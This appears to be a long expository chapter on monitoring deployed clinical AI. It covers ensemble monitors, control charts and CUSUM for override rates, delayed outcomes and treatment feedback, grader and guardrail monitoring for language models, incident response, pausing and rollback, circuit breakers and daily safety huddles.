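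Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models of differing design to find bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. A commercial, FDA-cleared product was already doing the same task, but a hospital sees only the product's answer and has no access to its workings. The five models read each scan independently and answer yes or no. The share of them that agrees with the product, from 0% to 100%, indicates how far a radiologist should trust that answer. On 2,919 scans, the results were:

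| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Models with the same task tend to fail on the same difficult scans. In the study by Fang and colleagues, all five monitoring models agreed with the product on 23% of its 592 errors, including 21 (35%) of the 60 bleeds it missed. These 21 bleeds were mostly very faint, and the false positives that all five models agreed with mostly had features that closely mimic a bleed. Fang and colleagues stress that the monitor and the product were wrong together in only a small percentage of all scans, but the counts look less reassuring as a share of the product's errors.

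Disagreement was also common when the product was right, so the team chose stricter thresholds for a warning. The monitor warns the radiologist about a reported bleed when no more than two of the five models agree with the product, and about a "no bleed" answer only when none agree. The value of a warning depends on how common bleeds are. When 30% of patients had one, which is close to the rate in an emergency department, warnings about "no bleed" answers raised accuracy by 3.4% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, closer to outpatient care, the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%. For answers that reported a bleed, the gains far exceeded the false alarms at every prevalence. These gains assume that radiologists would correct the errors the monitor flags.

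Few hospitals could build such a monitor themselves. The five models were trained on as many as 18,370 scans, and the benefits began to level off at around 10,000. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that each new use needs its own labeled data and that the monitor performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. A hospital with such a monitor could also chart the daily share of scans on which the models disagree, and a rise would be an early hint of drift.

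A clinician's decision to accept or override a recommendation is often the first available human judgment of it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists overrides among the clinical signals to monitor after launch, along with false positives, false negatives and late diagnoses. A change in the override rate is seldom easy to interpret. A rise may come from worse recommendations, a new guideline that the model lacks or one new clinician who distrusts the tool. A fall may be more worrying if it means clinicians have stopped reading the recommendations they accept. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking how long users take to respond. Fewer overrides combined with decisions made in two seconds would suggest inattention. Even a steady, low override rate is poor evidence that recommendations are good, because physicians in Biro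 and colleagues' simulation let many errors through.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Because the override rate varies from day to day by chance, staff can set its threshold with a control chart. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe such a chart as two curves: a chart statistic, calculated from the data so far, and a control limit. The alarm sounds when the statistic first exceeds the limit.

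Suppose clinicians normally override 8% of the invented service's recommendations. With 400 recommendations a day, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or 1.36 percentage points. The customary limits lie three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side of the mean:

*8% ± 3 × 1.36% = 3.9% to 12.1%*

If nothing has changed, about 0.27% of days fall outside these limits, or about one false alarm a year. If a bad update pushes the true override rate to 15%, the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm after the first full day. A rise to 9% is much harder to catch because fewer than 2% of days then exceed the upper limit. The alarm takes about two months on average, and in that time clinicians override about 240 more recommendations than usual.

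The chart is slow because it judges each day in isolation. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries small excesses forward:

*S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)*

Here *x_t* is the number of overrides on day *t* and *m* is the normal number, 32. The allowance *k* keeps the sum from climbing by chance, and a common choice is half the rise the provider wants to catch. A rise to 9% adds four overrides a day, so *k* is 2. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*. Starting from zero, a day with 38 overrides brings the sum to 4, a day with 31 lowers it to 1, and a day with 40 raises it to 7. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a run of days with few overrides does not offset a later rise.

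With *h* set at 28, the CUSUM also gives about one false alarm a year. After a rise to 9%, the sum climbs by an average of two a day and reaches the limit in about two weeks. The approximate average delays for rises of different sizes are:

| True override rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 1 year between false alarms | 1 year between false alarms |
| 9% | 2 months | 2 weeks |
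| 10% | 12 days | 5 days |
| 12% | 2 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |

The comparison slightly overstates the CUSUM's advantage, because this CUSUM detects only rises while the chart also detects falls. Adding a second sum to detect falls, with *h* at 33 for both, gives roughly as many false alarms as the chart and still detects the rise to 9% in about 16 days.

Both methods need a good estimate of what is normal. The formula for the standard deviation treats each recommendation as independent, but one skeptical clinician can override dozens in a shift. If the daily rate varies with a standard deviation of two points, the limits of 3.9% and 12.1% will produce a false alarm every three to four weeks. An estimate from ten days of data can easily be 8% when the normal rate is really 8.4%, and the CUSUM would then raise a false alarm about every eight weeks. Several months of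 the service's own records give a safer baseline, with separate figures for weekends if clinicians behave differently then.

### False alarms across many metrics

Staff can tolerate one false alarm a year, but a service has many metrics. If they check 40 of them daily against three-sigma limits, they should expect 40 × 0.27% = 0.108 false alarms a day, or about one every nine days. Real metrics tend to move together, which makes false alarms arrive in bunches without reducing their average number.

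Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes. At four sigma, all 40 metrics together produce about one false alarm a year, but the limits for the override rate become 2.6% and 13.4%, and the chart would take well over a year to catch a rise to 9%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, and adjust as new tests come in. A provider can also reserve immediate alarms for metrics that need action within hours and review the others at the next huddle.

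Control Tower's historical display marked a feature red when its drift was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 126 features, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. That was workable because a person looked at the display and could see how much each feature mattered to the model, but the same threshold would have produced a nuisance number of false alarms if it had triggered alarms automatically.

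Fixed cut-offs are simpler to explain. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25 or accuracy differs by more than 10% between subgroups. To calculate the PSI, an analyst divides patients into categories and adds up this quantity for each:

*(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)*

If age is split at 75, the share of older patients would have to rise from 30% to about 55% before the index passed 0.25. Many smaller changes could matter clinically. The subgroup rule ignores sample size. If the model is 90% accurate for everyone, measured accuracy in a subgroup of 20 patients will still fall more than ten points short by chance in about one check out of 23. In a subgroup of 10,000, a five-point gap would almost certainly be real but would not trigger an alert.

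### Outcomes that arrive late or change

Confirmed diagnoses and outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a model is right. A team can't fully score a 30-day readmission prediction until the 30 days are over. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* names two obstacles to performance monitoring: long prediction windows, such as six-month mortality, and labels that people have to assign by hand. If a six-month mortality model starts failing on January 1, the first complete results arrive in July. Early deaths are known sooner, but a team that compares them with six-month predictions will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

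Some cases never get a label to check the AI's output against. Feng and colleagues point to a long-known problem with diagnostic tests, in which the result itself affects whether a patient gets the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis. A hospital that confirms only the cases its AI flags will learn about false positives but little about missed disease.

When outcomes arrive, a provider should check both discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. A model that doubles every patient's predicted risk still ranks them correctly, but clinicians who treat everyone above 20% will treat too many. In Kopanitsa's four systems, calibration often drifted before any change in discrimination was detectable. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study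 by Chi and colleagues also found worse calibration while discrimination stayed fairly stable. The review found only 18 relevant studies, few of which monitored a system in live use, so the pattern needs more confirmation.

A useful alert can also complicate monitoring by preventing the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure holds, the prediction looks wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have had low blood pressure without treatment. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, would then be 40% without treatment. If treatment prevents half of these cases, the measured value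 falls to 20%, even though the model is as good as before.

Feng and colleagues describe the same problem for a model that predicts readmission, where a clinician can arrange a follow-up appointment within five days. If clinicians tend to treat the patients at highest predicted risk, the measured positive predictive value is too low, which can set off false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of patients marked low-risk who stay well, is too high, which can hide a real decline. Other feedback makes a model look better than it is. For instance, a hospital may be more willing to readmit someone the model has marked as high-risk.

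A provider that misreads the lower figure may retrain the model on the altered records. The new version could then learn that such patients usually do well and stop warning about them. According to El Arab and colleagues, a study by Kim and colleagues found that monitoring could avoid harmful retraining by accounting for this feedback.

One way to account for the effect of treatment on outcomes is to randomize which patients get the intervention, so that the untreated patients show what would have happened without it. That may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment of uncertain benefit, but it is hard to justify for fluids in a patient who is about to go into shock. The other way is to use ordinary records and adjust for each patient's chance of treatment. If clinicians treat 80% of flagged patients, for example, each untreated patient is counted as five. The adjustment fails if clinicians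 treat every flagged patient, which leaves nobody to compare them with, or if they leave patients untreated for reasons missing from the record.

What a provider tests also affects how quickly it detects a problem. It could require that the average predictive values stay above a minimum, which is easy to explain but can hide a decline in one subgroup. It could instead set a minimum for each subgroup, but this requires more data and more simultaneous tests. The strictest criterion Feng and colleagues consider is that predicted risks should not be overconfident for any subgroup. Testing for this can speed up detection, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a flaw that existed before launch.

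### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should consist of statistical hypothesis tests with stated error rates. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. By the time clinicians notice a decline in a tool's performance, patients may already have been seriously harmed.

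Their proposal begins with a test for a change in the data. The null hypothesis is that patients before and after launch come from the same distribution. If the test rejects it, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ:

*H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ*

*M₀* and *M₁* are the model's performance, such as its accuracy, before and after. The provider sets τ to the smallest fall in performance that would matter clinically. If the second test also rejects its null hypothesis, staff look for the patients most affected, collect more confirmed diagnoses for them and recalibrate the model.

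Feng and colleagues point out that a control chart is already a series of hypothesis tests, so the proposal is not a large break with established methods. Its main advantage is that the provider has to state how often the monitoring will raise a false alarm and how often it will miss a real decline, which lets others check the calculation. Separating changed data from worse performance is also sensible, since many changes in the patient population do no harm. The order of the tests is risky, though, because a model can get worse without any change that the first test detects.

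Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance when samples are large. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Mayo used for Control Tower, comparing two sets of a million risk scores each, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level. The usual tests also assume independent observations, but Control Tower scored the same inpatients repeatedly. Mayo's dashboard sensibly showed the size of each difference along with the *p* value.

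The performance test uses τ to avoid this problem, but it needs confirmed outcomes. Dolin and colleagues call the shortage of these outcomes an open problem and suggest choosing which cases to label and testing as the data accumulate. Tests that compare many features at once may also miss real changes. Dolin and colleagues' stronger claim, that formal tests should be standard, therefore fits metrics with plentiful labels better than it fits a rare outcome six months away.

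### Monitoring language models

Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their argument. Good practice for these models is unsettled, but IHI still expects teams to define how they will monitor a generative tool rather than rely on vague assurances.

Guardrails are filters that block or replace a language model's message, for example when it recommends a dose above a set maximum. The number of messages they stop provides an immediate signal. If guardrails normally stop 20 of the hypothetical service's messages a day and one morning stop 60, either the patients' questions or the model has changed. A fall to zero may mean that a guardrail has broken. Monitoring software can check this by sending an hourly test message that the guardrail should stop.

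Automated graders can check every message, but their errors make small increases in faults hard to detect. The filter in the sampling example flags 100 of 2,000 messages a day and catches 80% of the faulty ones. The daily count has a standard deviation of about ten, so the three-sigma limit is about 129. The average would reach that limit only if the service sent nearly 40 more faulty messages a day than its usual two. A daily chart of flags can therefore detect a fault that affects 2% of messages, but a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

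An update to the grader can also set off an alarm. If the new version wrongly flagged 6.5% of sound messages where the old one flagged 4.9%, the count would pass the limit even though the service was as safe as before. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that graders themselves need validation and continued oversight for each quality they judge. As a check, the grader can score the same set of human-graded messages every night, so that a change in its scores can't come from the patients or the service.

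The same idea can reveal an unannounced change in the service's own model. Suppose the invented service answers 200 fixed questions each night and a grader marks each answer as acceptable or not. Generated text varies between runs, so perhaps four marks differ from the usual result on an ordinary night, and the three-sigma limit is about ten. A new version that changed one mark in ten would produce about 20 differences. Staff have to compare the answers question by question because gains and losses can cancel out in the total, as they nearly did when Larsen and colleagues compared two mammography models. The questions should also pass through the same instructions and record templates as patients' messages, or the test will miss changes in those. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so staff still have to check whether the new answers are worse.

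Kellogg and colleagues argue that a traditional model always degrades because patients come to differ from those in its training data. They think the same decline is not inevitable for a general language model, which was not trained on one clinical task in one population, although its behavior may vary between populations in ways that are hard to predict. They propose monitoring by capability, which means grouping all the tasks that rely on the same skill of the same model. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarize hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to stand out. By looking at the three tasks together, the hospital finds that the model leaves out information when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three by shortening the input.

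The example is imagined, but the statistical argument is sound. Suppose the omission rates of three equally busy tasks each rise by one standard deviation of their daily variation. A three-sigma chart for a single task takes an average of 44 days to raise an alarm, while a chart of all three combined takes about ten. Three separate charts would produce a first alarm after about 15 days, but with three times as many false alarms as the combined chart, and the team that received the alarm might assume the problem was limited to its own task. If only one task has the fault, the combined chart is slower than the single-task chart, taking about 130 days, because the two unaffected tasks dilute the signal.

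Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need monitoring by task, and that nobody has yet listed all the capabilities or validated automatic measures for each. They add that staff may use language models with their own prompts without reporting it, and neither kind of chart will include those uses. For the invented service, a combined chart of omissions across messages and recommendations would be a reasonable addition if both come from the same model. The treatment recommendations should keep their own chart, since a fault confined to them could injure patients for months before the combined figures changed.

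## Acting between meetings: on-call staff, rollback and the power to pause

Someone must act on alarms that go off between daily huddles, so a provider needs on-call staff, a written guide to what they should do, and a rule about who may switch the service off.

Suppose the invented service loses its feed of medication lists at 9:05 on a Saturday, just after the 8:30 huddle. The model keeps answering patients without this information, and an hourly check raises an alarm at 10:00. If someone stops the replies at 10:15, about 100 will have gone out without the lists, compared with about 1,950 if everyone waited for Sunday's huddle.

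### The first hour

The response might run as follows:

1. At 10:04 the on-call engineer acknowledges the alarm, so the software doesn't page her backup. She opens a few recent records to check that the lists really are missing.
2. At 10:08 she phones the on-call clinician. They judge the severity by asking how many patients the fault has reached, since when, what those patients might do as a result, and whether messages are still going out.
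3. At 10:15 the clinician pauses the replies, including any that the model has written but not yet sent. He leaves on the step that picks out emergencies, because it doesn't use medication lists.
4. The fallback workflow starts, and patients' messages go to nurses. Returning to the previous version of the model wouldn't help, because the fault is in the feed.
5. Before repairing anything, the engineer saves the logs, the configuration and a copy of the model or its version number.
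6. At 10:30 staff see a notice that automatic replies are off and what to do instead. Patients learn that answers will be slower and whom to call if the matter is urgent.
7. A pharmacist reads the 100 or so messages that went out, starting with those about medicines, and phones any patient who may have had unsafe advice.
8. The engineer writes down what happened, what is still off and who is working on it, and passes this record to Sunday's huddle.

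Most of these steps appear in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The Council is a coalition of US healthcare organizations and companies that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its guide is mainly about cybersecurity but also covers models that get worse without being attacked. For each kind of incident, its playbook template has the provider write down in advance the warning signs, the first actions, a way to work out which patients and decisions were affected, the evidence to keep and the conditions for recovery. A repair or rollback can overwrite evidence, so the Council wants staff to save the model's state first.

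The fallback is the step most likely to fall short, because there may be too few staff to take over the work. At the average rate, 83 messages arrive each hour. If each takes a nurse three minutes, answering them all requires about four nurses, and a weekend shift may have only one to spare. That nurse would fall more than 60 messages behind every hour, so the fallback has to put urgent messages first. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends planning for outages of one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. It also warns of skill atrophy, in which staff who have relied on an AI system for a long time become worse at doing the work themselves.

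### Severity levels

The Council's template sorts incidents by cause and leaves the provider to decide how fast to respond. A severity scale can set those response times. The scale below is an example and doesn't come from any standard.

| Level | Example in the invented service | Acknowledge within | Protect patients within | Who may pause the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Messages recommend dangerous doses | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | The on-call engineer or the on-call clinician, acting alone |
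| 2 | The service answers without medication lists | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | The on-call clinician, or the engineer if the clinician can't be reached within 10 minutes |
| 3 | The override rate jumps, with no sign of harm | 1 hour | By the next huddle | The clinical owner, or the on-call clinician out of hours |
| 4 | A dashboard shows yesterday's figures | By the next huddle | No immediate risk | The daily huddle |

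When staff are unsure which of two levels applies, they should start at the higher one and step down once they know more. The provider should describe in its monitoring plan how it sets the alarms.

### Why someone on duty should hold the power

A committee takes too long to gather. Even if a conference call started within an hour, another 83 messages would go out in the meantime, and the members would mostly rely on what the on-call staff told them. A pause is also easy to reverse, so a mistaken one usually does less harm than a long argument about whether to pause. Restarting deserves more caution, and after a serious pause it should require the monthly committee's approval.

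The Council's guide is not entirely clear about whether one person can pause an AI system. Its chart of responsibilities has security and IT operations staff activate the kill switch, with the chief medical officer accountable for clinical safety and the chief information security officer for security. Another passage requires "multi-party authorization for high-impact actions" when staff disable or pause an AI system. A provider could meet both by letting one person start the fallback workflow and requiring two signatures for anything harder to undo, such as revoking credentials that other systems share. If every pause needed a second signature, a dangerous service would keep running while staff looked for someone to sign.

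*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that before launch, as part of the approval process, a hospital plan how it will pause or disable a tool, decide what workflow will replace it, and name the people accountable for final safety decisions. This advice comes from experienced people, through a workshop and conversations with health systems, and the paper does not measure its effect on patients.

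Switching off a useful tool can also harm patients. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 messages describe an emergency. The service replies within a minute, while nurses working through a backlog take three hours, so pausing the service for a day delays 20 emergency replies. If the fault affects one reply in 1,000, the pause prevents two faulty replies. Unless those two would have been very dangerous, the pause probably does more harm than good. Often the best choice is to restrict the service. Staff can switch it off for one kind of advice, one patient group or one site, or require a clinician to approve each message.

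Even afterwards, it can be hard to judge whether pausing a model was right. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan stopped the alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. This increase matched the nurses' reports. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study did not measure the model's accuracy or the pause's effect on patients, and whether the pause helped them remains unknown.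 Wong and colleagues still conclude that health systems using such alerts must be able to assess and disable them rapidly.

### On-call duty, staged release and rollback

Companies that run large online services have worked on the same problem for longer, under the name site reliability engineering. They keep a rota so that a trained person is always responsible for answering alarms. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the week, and a service that answers patients at night needs someone on call then. A clinic that cannot staff a rota could run the service only when somebody is available, or have the software start the fallback workflow automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm within 15 minutes.

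Google's *Incident Response* describes a command structure borrowed from firefighters. One person leads, another works on the fix, and a third keeps everyone informed. A Google Cloud engineer recounts that a colleague from the support team took over external communication less than seven minutes after the engineer declared an incident. The separation of jobs is the useful part for a hospital, because an engineer can't repair a system while answering calls from the wards.

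Google also tells responders to stop the effect on users before looking for the cause. In one outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers confirmed that users were affected by about 7 a.m. but had no plausible cause until 9:56. In its review, Google regretted that the team had no "generic mitigation", a blunt action that relieves users before anyone understands the fault.

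Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is the best-known action of this kind. It's worth trying early when trouble follows a release, since changes cause a large share of failures. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages at Google to changes, and Google Cloud (2018) lists new software releases among the top causes. No comparable figure is available for clinical AI. Rollback doesn't fix faults that have other causes. In the European outage, an engineer ruled out that day's release, and the trouble ended when staff deleted a corrupted file from Google's own European storage.

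An AI service is harder to roll back than ordinary software. Staff have to restore the model along with its instructions, tools, record templates and cut-offs, because nobody has tested the old model with a new cut-off. The old version also has to accept today's data. A provider should keep the last complete version ready to run, and should test switching back to it before each update goes live.

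In a staged release, a new version goes to a small share of users first. Suppose an update to the invented service spoils 1% of messages, and staff read 100 of the new version's messages at the end of each day. They will find the fault after about a day and a half on average. By then, about 32 faulty messages will have gone out if everyone received the update, or between one and two if only 5% of patients did. The first stage has to include the patients whom the provider worries about most, or a fault that affects only them will reach the full release undetected.

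A staged release helps only if the team keeps it paused until they understand the problem. In May 2017, a Google engineer noticed that a new version of the software for Google Home speakers was requesting certain files far too often, and he halted the release at 25% of users. Colleagues blamed a different, known bug, raised the server's limit and resumed the release. The new version reached every device on a Saturday, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. Google concluded that it should have held the release until it knew the cause, declared an incident earlier, and either released during business hours or paid for cover outside them. Hospitals can easily apply the last lesson by never updating an AI service on a Friday afternoon.

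### Error budgets, and why harm does not fit in one

People who want new features and people who want stability tend to disagree about when to stop making changes. Teams can settle this in advance with an *error budget*, an amount of failure beyond which changes stop. Thurgood defines it as one minus the reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9% that handles a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

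For the invented service, the provider might set a target that 99.9% of messages get a reply without a technical failure. The service receives 56,000 messages in four weeks, so its budget is 56 failures. A half-hour outage at the average rate would cause about 42 failures, or 75% of the budget. Thurgood's policy requires a written review, with at least one top-priority fix, after any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, as this outage would. If a second outage of the same length followed two weeks later, the total would reach 84 failures. All changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes would then stop until the count for the preceding four weeks was back within the budget. In a worked example from Google Cloud, an outage caused by a single bad release and ended by a rollback used 70% of a 30-day budget.

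A provider cannot treat harm to patients the same way. A budget works for unanswered messages because they are interchangeable and the patient can usually send the message again. Under a budget of 56 dangerous doses, staff would not have to act on the first 55. A death would drop out of the count after four weeks, and the count would be the same whether the 56 errors were spread across all patients or all affected people with kidney disease. Many harmful errors also go unnoticed, so the provider could exceed the budget without knowing.

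It is still reasonable to base the number of messages staff read on how many exposures to a rare fault are tolerable. But once staff find a harmful fault, they should act on it, however few exposures there have been. Even the downtime budget needs an exception for emergencies, where a missing reply can itself injure someone.

### Automatic circuit breakers

Software can take the first protective step without waiting for a person. An automatic *circuit breaker* restricts what a system may do when a measure crosses a limit. In the Saturday example, a breaker could have held the replies after, say, 20 consecutive patients had no medication list. At 83 messages an hour, that would have taken about 15 minutes, an hour less than it took the people involved.

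Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a more elaborate version for AI agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging nursing facility places for patients leaving the hospital. Fixed rules check every action the agent proposes before it takes effect. At level 0 the agent only drafts, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the agent may carry out defined low-risk administrative tasks alone. If near misses, delays, differences between patient groups or odd patterns of approval pass a limit, the breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. Events such as a failed delivery should trigger a response within seconds and can also stop an action already under way. Slower signals such as drift go through a CUSUM over a longer window and can only lower the level. A kill switch can shut down a whole workflow.

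ClinGuard has not been tested in live care. Wu and colleagues ran it on one workstation, using synthetic patients and past hospital records, and planted faults in the agent's proposals. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic data and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records. Most of the missed faults were missing prerequisites. The required admission document was also absent from the unaltered proposals, so the check often flagged both versions, which the test did not count as a catch. The researchers derived the faults from the rules that ClinGuard enforces, so the results show that the checks work as built but are weak evidence of how well they catch errors that arise on their own.

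A more serious gap is that no proposal was approved in these tests, partly because the records lacked required forms. Any faulty proposals were therefore blocked along with the rest, and the tests cannot show how much sound work ClinGuard would hold up. The kill switch took about 0.13 milliseconds, which suggests that noticing a fault and deciding to act will take up nearly all of the response time. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke Health in which hospital units switch to the system at random times. The agent will at first only draft, and will later act with human approval.

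False trips are the main practical objection to breakers. With 40 metrics and three-sigma limits, the invented service has a false alarm about every nine days, and stopping the service each time would be intolerable. Breakers should therefore monitor only a few measures that directly indicate danger, with wide limits, and should restrict what the service may do before switching it off. The usual restriction is to require human approval, but approving 2,000 messages a day at three minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time. A breaker should be able to remove permissions but never restore them, because a measure can return to normal while the fault remains.

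### Drills and systems that a vendor runs

A fallback that nobody has practiced may not work when it is needed. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants providers to test each fallback at least yearly, and more often for higher-risk systems, and to have staff demonstrate that they can carry it out. It also recommends a yearly discussion exercise with clinical, technical, privacy and legal staff, covering each kind of incident at least once every two years. The provider can also break a test copy of the service on a Sunday evening and measure the time until the last message stops. This can reveal problems that a discussion will not, such as an out-of-date pager number or a night nurse who has no login.

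Many hospitals cannot roll back their AI because a vendor runs it, but they can still control whether its output reaches anyone. Michigan stopped the alerts from Epic's model at its own hospitals, and a hospital can also hide a score or cut the connection to an outside service. The hospital should test these controls itself, since the vendor's help desk may be closed when it needs to use them. Joyce and colleagues add that a vendor's tool still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, often somebody from IT, and that vendors should point out any version change that could affect safety.

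The Council recommends that vendors report a compromised or corrupted model without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where law or contract requires notice. The invented service sends 6,000 messages in 72 hours, so the hospital can't rely on the vendor's warning and has to monitor the output itself. In its contract, the hospital can also negotiate for a contact who answers at night, advance notice of updates, and the right to stay on the previous version for a month after each update.

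The Council's guide also warns that several products may depend on the same underlying model. If the invented service and its backup both call the same company's language model, an outage or a bad update to that model disables both, so people must be able to run the fallback workflow without it.

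## The daily huddle

In the Saturday example, the engineer's notes go to the people who meet at 8:30 the next morning. Hospitals call this a *safety huddle*, a short meeting held at the same time every day to cover recent safety events, the risks staff expect that day and the actions still open. *Structured shift huddle training and its influence on nurses’ knowledge, safety awareness* distinguishes it from a handover, in which one clinician passes responsibility for particular patients to the next. In a huddle, staff look for risks to the whole team's work, and they still need the handover.

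A hospital in College Station, Texas, has held huddles since it opened in August 2013. Menon, Singh and colleagues describe the first year in *Safety huddles to proactively identify and address electronic health record safety*. Every weekday, 30 to 40 people from the clinical, administrative and information technology departments met for 15 minutes, chaired by a hospital leader. They reported safety concerns and "great catches" from the previous 24 hours, then problems they expected in the next 24. Small groups stayed behind to deal with anything that needed more time. Unresolved problems went to the quality department, and the outcomes were reported at a later huddle.

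Ward staff often find problems that they have no power to fix. Some hospitals therefore run *tiered huddles*, which *Preserving Organizational Resilience, Patient Safety, and Staff Retention during COVID-19* describes as meetings of about 15 minutes that start with front-line staff and move quickly up to senior leaders. At least one person from each meeting attends the next and reports its problems there. If nurses report at 7:30 that a new infusion pump shows the wrong units, their manager can tell the department at 8:15, and the head of department can tell the hospital's leaders at 9:00. Tiers also help people connect reports from different wards, such as two odd AI recommendations that staff on each ward may have dismissed as one-offs.

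### What studies of hospital huddles have found

Most studies of huddles compare the same wards before and after huddles began, with no control group. A systematic review by Franklin and colleagues covered 24 studies, only two of them controlled. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* (Chang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the review's results as generally positive for huddles within one unit, with good evidence on hospital-wide huddles only beginning to appear. *Huddles and their effectiveness at the frontlines of clinical care*, a scoping review, concludes more firmly that huddles improve teamwork and that the benefits can reach patients.

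One of the larger programs, Huddle Up for Safer Healthcare (HUSH), tried to establish huddles on 92 wards in five English hospitals. *Fidelity and the impact of patient safety huddles on teamwork and safety* (Lamming, Montague and colleagues, 2021) reports on 2,850 survey responses collected from staff before and after. Average answers improved on 26 of 27 questions about teamwork and safety, and the overall safety grade that staff gave their ward rose from 3.81 to 4.03 out of five. Doctors were the only group whose grade did not improve. The changes were small, other safety projects were running in the same hospitals, and the two surveys may not have reached the same people.

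The study is more useful as a measure of *fidelity*, meaning how closely the huddles followed the plan. HUSH defined a huddle by nine features, and observers who attended 66 huddles saw an average of 4.9 of those features. Staff discussed who was at risk that day in 95% of huddles, and 97% seemed free of blame. But staff reviewed harm since the last huddle in only 35%, the most senior clinician led 9%, and no ward looked at its run chart, a graph of harm over time. Wards also overestimated their progress, with 75 reporting that huddles had become routine when observers could confirm this on only 64.

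Lamming and colleagues suggest that some of the nine features may not be essential. That is plausible on a ward, where staff can see many of the dangers themselves. But nobody in a meeting about an AI service has seen yesterday's 2,000 messages, so without the charts, the group would have little more than anecdotes.

Four surgical units in Seoul held huddles for 12 weeks. In *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, Lee, Dahinten and colleagues (2023) surveyed 89 nurses before and after and found significant improvement in six of nine outcomes, including organizational learning and the nurses' ratings of patient safety. Nurses said they spoke up more often, but the unit's climate for speaking up, mutual support and job satisfaction did not improve significantly. Chang and colleagues mistakenly list the climate among the improvements. The researchers chose units whose managers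 were willing to take part, and all nine outcomes are the nurses' own opinions.

*Patient safety culture assessment before and after safety huddle implementation* (Moraes, Almeida and Carvalho, 2024) describes huddles held on 105 days at a 119-bed hospital in Brazil, using a checklist of 23 yes-or-no questions. Of the 176 staff who answered surveys both before and after implementation, the share who rated patient safety as excellent rose from 24.4% to 43.8%. The number who said they had reported any adverse events fell from 56 to 35. That could mean fewer events or less reporting, and the study can't distinguish the two.

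Chang and colleagues describe a daily 15-minute safety brief that their children's hospital, part of a general hospital in Massachusetts, began in October 2021. Departments reported from a template that covered staffing, equipment, drug shortages, families' concerns and patients who needed close watching. Staff returned to each open problem every day until they had solved it or passed it to a higher-level huddle. The number of concerns fell from 6.0 a day to 1.7 after four months, then rose again, and averaged 3.4 over the year. The researchers say the fall may reflect faster repairs, changed habits or fatigue, and they had no control group or earlier data to compare it with.

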